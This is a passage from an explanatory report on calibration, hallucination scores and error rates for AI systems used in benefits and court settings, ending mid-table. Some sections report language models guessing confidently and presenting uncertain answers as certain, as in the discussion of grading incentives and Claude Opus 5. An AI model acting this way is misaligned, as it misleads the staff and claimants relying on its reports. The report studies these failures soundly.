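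Recalibration also depends on the checked answers being marked correctly. If reviewers marked wrong summaries as right, the new scores will reproduce those mistakes. The new scores may also become unreliable when the cases change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reviews earlier experiments which found that accuracy and calibration both get worse on data unlike the training data. A benefits office that starts receiving files from a new hospital may need to recalibrate.

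### Calibration within groups

A confidence score that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for an identifiable group of people. After recalibration, 340 of the 400 answers marked 85% are right, so the score matches accuracy overall. If 300 of the 400 came from typed files, with 270 right, and 100 came from handwritten files, with 70 right, then accuracy is 90% for typed files and 70% for handwritten ones. Claimants with handwritten records face twice the error rate that the score implies, 30% rather than 15%, and the overall ECE doesn't reveal this.

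Calibration within groups requires the score to match accuracy in each group. The developer can often achieve this by recalibrating the score on each group's own data, if there is enough data and the law allows the use of group membership. But calibration within groups doesn't make the score equally useful to everyone. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that people in groups that are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores. If an office gave extra help to the claimants with the highest scores, fewer people from such a group would receive it, even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

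The best-known dispute about calibration and fairness concerns COMPAS, a score from Northpointe (now equivant) that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered its use in sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests in the two years after scoring. It treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". A false positive here is a person labelled higher risk whom police did not rearrest in that period, and a false negative is a person labelled low risk whom they did.

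| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Rearrested, of those labelled higher risk | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe disagreed, citing the last row, where the label meant much the same for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the score. Police rearrested 29% of white defendants and 35% of black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% of those rated medium, and 73% and 75% of those rated high. The AUROC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants.

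Both sets of figures are correct, and mathematics prevents a score like this from satisfying both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the link between them. If p is a group's base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

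If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The differences can be large. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and each person receives a score of either 0.6 or 0.2. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and people with a score of 0.6 count as higher risk.

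| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 0.6: people (of whom reoffend) | 750 (450) | 250 (150) |
| Score 0.2: people (of whom reoffend) | 250 (50) | 750 (150) |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 60% (300 of 500) | 14% (100 of 700) |
| False negative rate | 10% (50 of 500) | 50% (150 of 300) |

Among people who would never reoffend, those in Group 1 are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group 2, even though in both groups exactly 60% of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend.

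Changing the threshold doesn't remove the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a similar conflict arises without any threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. The example fails the third condition, because the average scores among people who do not reoffend are 0.44 and 0.26. All three conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The result applies to human judgement as much as to software.

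In defense of COMPAS, Flores and colleagues also argued that Northpointe had built the scale for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had studied defendants awaiting trial, and that combining medium with high risk was misleading. The first objection is a fair criticism of the county too, since it was using the scale on defendants awaiting trial. The second does not account for the racial disparity. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them increased.

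ProPublica and Northpointe both missed an error in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whom it had not followed for the full two years, but had dropped people with equally short follow-up who had not reoffended. Correcting this lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36%. The share of "higher risk" defendants who were rearrested fell from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates did not change, because the error involved only people who had reoffended. The error therefore distorted the figures Northpointe relied on much more than those ProPublica relied on.

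A deeper problem is that the score is supposed to predict crimes, but the data only record arrests. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, a score can match arrest rates perfectly and still overstate the risk from black defendants, and a calibration test on the same arrest records can't detect this bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes most of the bias in COMPAS to this disparity in arrests.

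People also disagree about whether equal false positive rates are a proper goal. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that they do not measure fairness. If so, the theorems reveal no conflict between two worthwhile goals. The small example somewhat supports this view, since the gap arises only because more people in Group 1 have the higher score. ProPublica answered Northpointe from the perspective of defendants whom the score misclassified, and if a flag leads to detention, harmless members of one group are detained more often than those of the other. A judge can use calibration to interpret a score, but not to decide whether detention is a fair response to it.

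This problem is easier to address for an AI confidence score. The score predicts whether the system's own output is correct, so the base rate for each group is the system's accuracy for that group. If software reads typed files better than handwritten ones, correct summaries of handwritten files will tend to receive lower scores, and claimants with handwritten files may wait longer while staff check the summaries. A developer can improve how the software reads handwriting, which would narrow the difference in accuracy, whereas it cannot change how often defendants reoffend.

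### What a regulator should ask to see

The most useful document is the table behind the reliability diagram, with the number of answers at each score, the number of those that were correct and the margin of error. If the table lists every score separately, readers can calculate ECE, the Brier score and AUROC from it, but they cannot reconstruct the table from a published ECE. They can also see from the table whether the errors are in the range of scores where staff act without checking.

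If the provider has grouped the scores, it should also report the Brier score with its three parts and the AUROC, alongside the results for a constant score equal to overall accuracy. This comparison helps identify scores that are well calibrated but don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The provider should choose the bins before the test and repeat the calculation with at least one other binning rule. If it has recalibrated the score, it should report results only from answers not used in the recalibration.

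Calibration reports should list missing scores separately. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculated accuracy over all responses but calibration only over those with a valid confidence score, because some models failed to give one. This is reasonable in research, but a provider could use it to leave difficult cases out of the calibration results.

The regulator should ask for the same table for each group on which the software might perform differently, including groups defined by the type of record, along with each group's average confidence score for right answers and for wrong answers. These measures cannot all be equal across groups when accuracy differs, so the provider should state which one it has tried to equalise and why.

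Checking whether confidence scores match accuracy could take a lot of staff time. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points requires nearly 400 checked answers. Doing this for five score bands in each of two groups would require about 4,000, and if each answer comes from a different file that takes two hours to read, the work would take 8,000 hours. A regulator could reasonably require that precision only for the band in which staff would stop checking answers, and accept wider margins of error for the other bands. This would reduce the number of files needed at that precision to about 800.

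## How language-model confidence and hallucination scores perform in tests

If a provider has no such table, a buyer can still learn something by asking how the software produces its percentage. Researchers have tested each of the common methods, but mostly on exam questions and often on models far smaller than the best ones on sale. A method that works well on one model may not work well on another.

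### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a raw number, or logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

> p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σ e^(ℓ_j)

On a multiple-choice question, a tester needs only the logits for the option letters to calculate the model's confidence. If A, B, C and D have logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, then e⁴ is 54.6 and the four exponentials add up to 78.4, so A has a probability of 54.6/78.4, or 70%. B has 26%, C has 3% and D has 1%. The model answers A, with a confidence score of 70%.

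The formula divides 100% among the listed options, so one of them can receive a high probability even if all of them are wrong. For free text, which has no list of options, the usual methods combine the probabilities of all the tokens. Suppose "No treatment for heart failure since 2023" takes 20 tokens, of which the year has a probability of 40% and the other 19 have 99% each. Multiplying them gives 33%, but multiplication also lowers the score of longer text, and 20 tokens at 95% each would give only 36%. The geometric mean corrects for length but gives 95% in both cases, so the caseworker would see 95% beside a line whose most important token had a probability of 40%.

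A model also divides its probability between different wordings of the same fact, such as "no treatment since 2023" and "untreated since 2023". Each wording can therefore have a low score even when nearly all the probability is on that fact.

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on this method. That research found that models trained only to predict text were reasonably well calibrated, but that calibration was worse after further training on human preferences, which most chatbots receive.

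### Confidence stated in words

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to add a percentage to its answer. The model generates this percentage the same way it generates the rest of the text. Nothing ensures that answers marked "90%" are right 90% of the time, though some models' percentages do match their accuracy well.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models had to give an answer and a confidence score for each question. In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct. The table shows confident errors, which are wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions.

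| Model | Original: accuracy | Original: average confidence | Original: confident errors | Option removed: chose "insufficient" | Option removed: average confidence | Option removed: confident errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 25% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 22% | 16% | 97% | 83% |
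| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% | over 99% | 76% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was wrong half the time and confident in almost every wrong answer. Both used the same method, so a buyer learns little about a product's quality from knowing that it shows "confidence stated by the model".

GPT-5 was poorly calibrated in the second test, where its ECE rose to 0.60. It chose a wrong option for 81% of the questions, more often than GPT-4o did. But its stated confidence fell, and only 23% of its wrong answers were confident, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A doctor who checked every answer with a score of 80% or less would have caught most of GPT-5's errors.

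The second test was somewhat unfair to the models because the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, even though it was missing from the list. A model could identify the right diagnosis, not find it among the options, and reasonably reject the option saying there was too little information. "None of the above" would have been a better replacement. The Llama figures also need caution, because the paper elsewhere gives that model's total error rate as 80%, which is lower than its rate of confident errors.

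The researchers also added warnings to the original questions. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Average confidence fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But they removed no clinical details, so the questions were as easy to answer as before, and a large fall in confidence would have been a mistake. A test that deleted a symptom or laboratory result would be more relevant to the caseworker, whose files may lack records that a hospital never sent.

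Token probabilities were sometimes better than stated confidence when the correct option was missing. Llama's token probabilities averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that each of four equally likely options would receive, while its stated confidence averaged 97%. But GPT-4o's token probabilities averaged 88%, slightly higher than its stated confidence. The researchers could not compare the two measures for GPT-5 because OpenAI's interface did not supply token probabilities.

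Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Senoglu and colleagues did this with MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, two small models that answer questions about medical images. They made four versions of each training question by combining the original image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. If it was right seven times with the original image and three times with the black one, the training pushed its stated confidence towards 70% for the first version and 30% for the second. Other parts of the training discouraged extreme scores and kept the model's answers close to those it had given before.

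Training lowered MedGemma's ECE, averaged over three sets of questions, from 0.42 to 0.16 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.69, without reducing its accuracy. Most of the gain in AUROC came from the set that the training questions were drawn from, where it rose from 0.63 to 0.93. On a second set it rose from 0.53 to 0.64. On the third and hardest set, MedGemma got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, and its AUROC stayed close to 0.5 although its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.18. Training had lowered its confidence on those questions without helping it separate right answers from wrong ones.

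ECE was again a poor guide to the best method. On the dataset used for training, a method that combines answers to several differently worded prompts had a lower ECE than the trained model (0.05 against 0.18), but its AUROC was only 0.69 because its scores stayed close to the average accuracy.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model gives the same answer every time, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary after grouping them by meaning, so "2023" and "the year 2023" count as the same answer.

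The software generates several answers to one question. A second model then compares them in pairs, and puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. With p as the share of answers in each group, the score is:

> H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the benefits software answers "When was she last treated for heart failure?" ten times. Seven answers mean 2023, two mean 2024 and one means that she was never treated. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy H, using natural logarithms, is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. Some systems divide by that maximum, which turns 0.80 into 0.35. Measuring the chance of an error requires a test with checked answers, so 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance of an error.

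The score also applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it is 0.80 whether the software shows the caseworker "2023", which seven of the ten answers support, or "never", which only one supports. Showing the share of answers that agree with the displayed one would avoid this problem.

If all ten answers are the same, H is zero even if they are all wrong. This could happen if the software failed to load the page that records the 2024 treatment, because every answer would then rely on the same incomplete file. Comparing answers cannot reveal an error they all share, however many are generated.

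Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, who brought semantic entropy to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024, said it was meant to detect only what they called confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its AUROC averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning. Agreement between answers also did better in the previous section's comparison on 842 questions, with twice the resolution of stated confidence.

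### Detectors trained on a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token of a text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for texts that people have checked, then train a small program, called a probe, to distinguish sound texts from hallucinated ones. The probe can then use the numbers for a new text to estimate the probability of a hallucination. This takes much less computation than generating ten answers. It might also catch some errors that the model repeats in every answer, if the numbers for those errors differ from the numbers for correct answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which usually rules out a hospital or benefits office that rents a commercial model.

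In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Preiß (2025) tested 130 probe designs. He measured them with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations that the probe flags, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best results reached 0.82 on the HaluEval benchmark. The two designs he chose for further testing also beat, on average, the earlier probes he compared them with.

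Neither design worked well on benchmarks other than the one he had trained it on. Training on two benchmarks in succession sometimes reduced the loss. He also trained the two designs on eight language models. One design performed about equally well on all eight, and the other got worse as the models got larger.

A likely reason is that a probe learns features of its training examples that have little to do with truth. One of the three benchmarks, ReFact, consists of texts in which researchers hid false facts, and a probe may learn the style of the insertions. Preiß also tried to locate the false passages in these texts. The method's accuracy reached 96% even though it did not mark the passages precisely, probably because false words were rare. If only 4% of the words in a text are false, a detector that never flags anything is 96% accurate.

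The provider of the benefits software could therefore report an excellent result for a probe that fails on medical files.

### A second model as judge

A developer can also use a second language model, called a judge, to check the first. The judge splits the output into separate claims and decides whether the source supports each one. The hallucination score is the share of claims it marks as unsupported. The ten-sentence summary described earlier had 25 claims, five of them unsupported by the file, so a perfect judge would give it 0.20. This is not the probability that the summary contains a hallucination, which is 1 because five claims are unsupported. A judge that missed two of the five would give 0.12, making the summary look more accurate than it is.

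A version that needs less computing power replaces the judge with an entailment model, a smaller program trained to detect whether one passage implies another. The model estimates the probability that the source implies each claim, and the software averages these probabilities.

Judges can also mark answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. In HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, a language model applies criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such tests can reward longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy the criteria. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's score falls further, from 57.2 to 51.8, because its answers were longer.

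Judges using a rubric can also miss an invented statement if no criterion covers it. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the company's version of a benchmark for legal work, in which judges now compare each document with its sources as well as the rubric. Work that meets every criterion but contains a serious hallucination gets no credit. A provider who reports that a judge approved 95% of its summaries should say whether the judge checked them against the sources, a rubric or both.

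### Six methods on the same small models

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six methods on 600 answers from four models that are very small by current standards, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; Natural Questions, taken from Google searches; and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

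| Method | What raises the hallucination score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-evaluation | The model gives its own claims low ratings out of 10 | 0.69 |
| Self-consistency | Five answers have few claims in common | 0.64 |
| Entailment model | The evidence does not imply the claims | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, reversed | Five answers have similar meanings | 0.53 |
| Judge, reversed | The judge finds the claims supported | 0.51 |
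| Search and entailment, reversed | Passages found by searching imply the claims | 0.45 |

The last three methods tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores before calculating these results. Anyone using the original semantic entropy scores to decide which answers to check would have done slightly worse than by choosing at random. Users need a set of checked answers to know whether to reverse a score.

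Cherif explains the semantic entropy results by suggesting that small models repeat the same misconception when they are wrong and vary their answers when they are right. The results for the separate question sets give this plausible explanation little support. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most, reversing the semantic entropy scores lowered their AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.45. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the original scores had a respectable AUROC of 0.69 on that set and 0.62 on Natural Questions. The clearest failure was on the science questions, where the original AUROC was 0.30, but only five of those 200 answers were hallucinations. The study is therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy in general, but better evidence that the direction of a score can change with the model and the questions.

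The mix of questions affects the other results too. The models hallucinated in 93% of answers to TruthfulQA, 74% to Natural Questions and 2.5% to the science questions, so a method could get a good overall AUROC partly by giving different scores to different types of question. Self-evaluation, the best method overall, had an AUROC of 0.71 on TruthfulQA but only 0.56 on Natural Questions.

The self-consistency results show most directly how misleading agreement can be. Cherif sorted the 600 answers by self-consistency score and divided them into eight equal groups. In the group with the most agreement, average confidence was 93%, but 36% of the answers were hallucinations. In the group with the least agreement, 73% were hallucinations, so the score was somewhat informative.

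The judge and the search method each gave nearly the same score to every answer. The judge's result is weak evidence of what a strong model could do in that role, because the study used only language models small enough to run on one modest graphics card. The entailment model was also tested under difficult conditions, since only Natural Questions comes with a source passage for each question, but it did worst on that set, with an AUROC of 0.41.

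### Why models guess

Models often give a confident answer when a safer option is available, as in the test with the correct option removed. In a 2025 paper, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that this results from how models learn and how developers grade them. OpenAI presented the paper in *Why language models hallucinate*.

A model first learns by predicting text. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but imitating text does not teach it when to do so.

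Later training could correct this, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs k points, and that an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is:

> p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. A penalty of one point makes it worthwhile only above 50%, and a penalty of nine points only above 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the instructions and adding it to the main tests that developers compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the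 tests that reward guessing.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the other model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It would still rank first on accuracy, but deducting even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

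The argument that grading encourages guessing is convincing but incomplete, and changing the grades may not be enough to stop it. People may abandon a product that often declines to answer, so developers have a commercial reason to keep rewarding guesses. That reason is weaker in a hospital or benefits office, where a wrong answer does more harm and staff can look up what the software leaves out. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. If the training text repeats a false statement many times, the model may assign it a high probability, and no penalty would lead it to decline.

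The first part of the argument is also less relevant to the caseworker than the second. No pattern can predict the date of her claimant's last treatment, but her software has the file and doesn't need to recall the date. Its errors are more likely to come from misreading the file or from filling a gap where a record is missing. Grading that rewards guesses would encourage gap-filling.

### Frontier models in late 2026

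Artificial Analysis already penalizes wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test, which asks factual questions in fields that include health and law. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Some of this improvement must come from better factual knowledge, since no model can score 67 without getting at least 67% of the questions right.

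Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, so when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. An earlier version, Claude Fable 5, had the same weakness. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), it led on both factual recall and the net score but ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it did not have the right one.

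Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's unsuccessful responses that were wrong answers and not refusals to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a buyer should ask for accuracy as well. Declining works as a confidence score with only two levels, and a model that is good at deciding when to decline may still attach inaccurate confidence percentages to the answers it gives. The one-point penalty for a wrong answer also makes guessing worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% sure, which is too low a threshold for stopping someone's benefits.

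OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. Because OpenAI chose only conversations with reported errors, the results do not show how often the model hallucinates in normal use. They also measure the accuracy of the answers, not of any scores attached to them.

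Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a less favourable result. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. Both can happen if the newer model answers more questions. For example, out of 100 questions, the older model might get 60 right and 10 wrong and decline 30, while the newer one gets 68 right and 12 wrong and declines 20. The company also found that Opus 5 surprisingly often presented an answer as certain when it was unsure of it. If the provider of the benefits software switched to a newer model because it was more accurate, the summaries might improve while the percentages beside them became less reliable.

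## Finding the error rate at the point where someone acts

Under *Daubert*, judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate, but no AI system has just one. The rate depends on the cases people give the system, the threshold (the score at which they act differently), what they do next, and the total by which a tester divides the errors.

Police in London use live facial recognition to compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. In 2024–25 the software produced 2,077 alerts at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The other 10, or 0.5% of alerts, were wrong. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which implies dividing the same 10 errors by about 3.3 million faces. For an officer responding to an alert, the chance that the software has flagged the wrong person is 0.5%, while a passer-by's chance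 of being flagged by mistake is 0.0003%.

### What a threshold costs

The benefits office faces the same question when it decides which summaries to accept unread. The 1,000 checked answers used earlier to explain calibration had scores of 0.95 (400 answers, 60 wrong), 0.75 (400, 120 wrong) and 0.55 (200, 100 wrong). If staff find every error in the answers they check, the possible thresholds give these results:

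| Accept without checking | Answers accepted | Errors passed | Error rate among accepted answers | Answers to check | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores of 0.75 and above | 800 | 180 | 22.5% | 200 | 100 |
| Scores of 0.95 only | 400 | 60 | 15% | 600 | 220 |
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 280 |

The software is the same in every row, but its error rate among accepted answers ranges from 15% to 28%. Stricter thresholds also bring diminishing returns. Staff find one error per 3.3 checks when they start checking the 0.75 answers, but only one per 6.7 checks when they go on to the 0.95 answers. At two hours per check, each error caught among the 0.95 answers takes about 13 hours of work.

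Whether 13 hours is too much depends on how much harm an error does. If a check takes c hours and an uncaught error is as bad as losing h hours of staff time, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is greater than c/h. If the office considers a wrongly refused benefit as bad as losing 40 hours, c/h is 2/40, or 5%, and staff should check every answer in the table, because even the most confident ones are wrong 15% of the time. A developer can supply the table, but the office has to decide how much harm an error does.

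### Why the same flag can be mostly right or mostly wrong

Many products show a flag instead of a score, so the provider has already chosen the threshold. Suppose a hallucination flag catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. A buyer can't conclude from these rates that most flagged answers are wrong, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong.

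| Among 10,000 answers | 2% wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 1,600 |
| Right answers flagged | 980 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% (160 of 1,140) | 67% (1,600 of 2,400) |
| Wrong answers passed | 40 | 400 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 0.5% (40 of 8,860) | 5.3% (400 of 7,600) |

The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If b is the base rate, s the share of wrong answers that the flag catches and f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags, then:

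> PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With a base rate of 2%, six out of seven flags are false alarms. Staff who learn this from experience may start to ignore the flags, including the 160 correct ones. In one external test of a real product, Epic's sepsis alert, about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The table also shows that better software can make a flag look worse. If the provider improves the summaries so that 2% are wrong instead of 20%, the flag's PPV falls from 67% to 14%, even though the flag works as before. Claimants are still better off, since 40 errors pass instead of 400. A provider should therefore report s and f, which a buyer can combine with the error rate in its own files. But s and f can also change if those files contain different kinds of error, so the buyer still needs to test the flag on them.

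### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the provider tests 300 accepted answers and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent tests would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out error rates of about 1% or more, but not lower ones. For n tests without an error, the exact upper bound is:

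> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

A claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000 tests without an error. One error is enough to raise the required number to about 4,700.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that companies could meet *Daubert*'s error rate factor with a different bound, known as Hoeffding's inequality. It adds a fixed margin to the observed error rate. With δ as the accepted chance that the bound is too low, here 5%:

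> upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 300 tests the margin is 7.1 percentage points, whatever the observed rate.

| Errors in 300 tests | Observed rate | Exact upper bound | Hoeffding upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 13% | 17% |

Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it allows for the most variable results possible, which occur when about half the answers are wrong. Results vary much less when errors are rare. Using Hoeffding's inequality to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million tests without an error. The inequality is useful when a marker can give partial credit, which the exact bound does not allow, but the exact bound is better when answers are either right or wrong. Perrier also mentions binomial intervals as an alternative.

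Both bounds assume that the tests are independent. If the 300 answers are lines from 15 files, and one badly scanned file can spoil 20 lines at once, the office has learned much less than it would have from 300 separate files. The provider must also choose the threshold before the test. If it tries several thresholds on the same 300 answers and reports one that let no errors through, the 1% bound no longer holds.

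Most products work in several stages, and Perrier proposes combining the stages' error rates. Suppose the software misses the relevant page 5% of the time, misstates what it finds 3% of the time, and has a checking program that fails 2% of the time. If these failures are independent and any one of them makes the result wrong, the total error rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%. Perrier uses an upper bound for each stage's error rate and gives the total the same confidence level as each bound. This overstates the confidence, because three bounds that each have a 5% chance of being too low guarantee only 85% confidence together. Testing the finished output avoids this problem and the need to assume that the stages fail independently.

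### What fingerprint and firearms examiners learned

This argument took place in forensic science a decade ago. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (PCAST, 2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, examined methods for deciding whether two samples, such as fingerprints or bite marks, come from the same source. Many of these methods depend on an examiner's judgement, and courts had accepted some of them for decades because the examiners were experienced.

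The advisers wanted black-box studies, in which researchers who know which pairs of samples match give many pairs to examiners and record only their answers. Because the design ignores the examiner's reasoning, it is equally suitable for a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. A PCAST presentation summarised the evidence for seven methods. Two had clear tests supporting them, one had a single well-designed test, and three had no empirical tests. For the seventh, the issue was the range of samples for which tests had established reliability.

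A false positive in these studies is a declared match between samples from different sources. PCAST reported the observed false positive rate and its upper bound at 95% confidence, excluding comparisons in which the examiner reached no conclusion.

| Study | False positives | Observed rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
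| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The error rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25, perhaps partly because 35 of the 42 errors in the Miami-Dade study may have been clerical. Excluding those 35 gives an upper bound of 1 in 73, but a clerical error in a real case could still lead to a conviction. In the firearms study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the overall rate of 1 in 66 is too high for most of the examiners and far too low for those five.

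The FBI (2016) objected that the advisers had created their own criteria without showing that scientists accepted them, and had not explained how many studies were enough. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) called the criteria "unilaterally imposed" and insisted that admissibility was for the courts to decide.

The complaint about the number of studies was fair. Laboratories can't plan their research around a standard that doesn't specify how many studies are needed, and AI providers would have the same complaint about a regulator that left the number open. The prosecutors were also right that courts decide what to admit, but a judge who wants to know the error rate still needs somebody to have measured it. Neither objection supplied the missing evidence. When PCAST asked for any well-designed published studies it had overlooked, 26 parties responded, and the Justice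 Department concluded that it had none to add. In the same addendum, PCAST noted that the acceptable error rate depends on the context.

### Inconclusive answers and AI systems that abstain

The firearms figure depends heavily on how one counts examiners who reached no conclusion. In 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, examiners correctly excluded a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The same results give three error rates:

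| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
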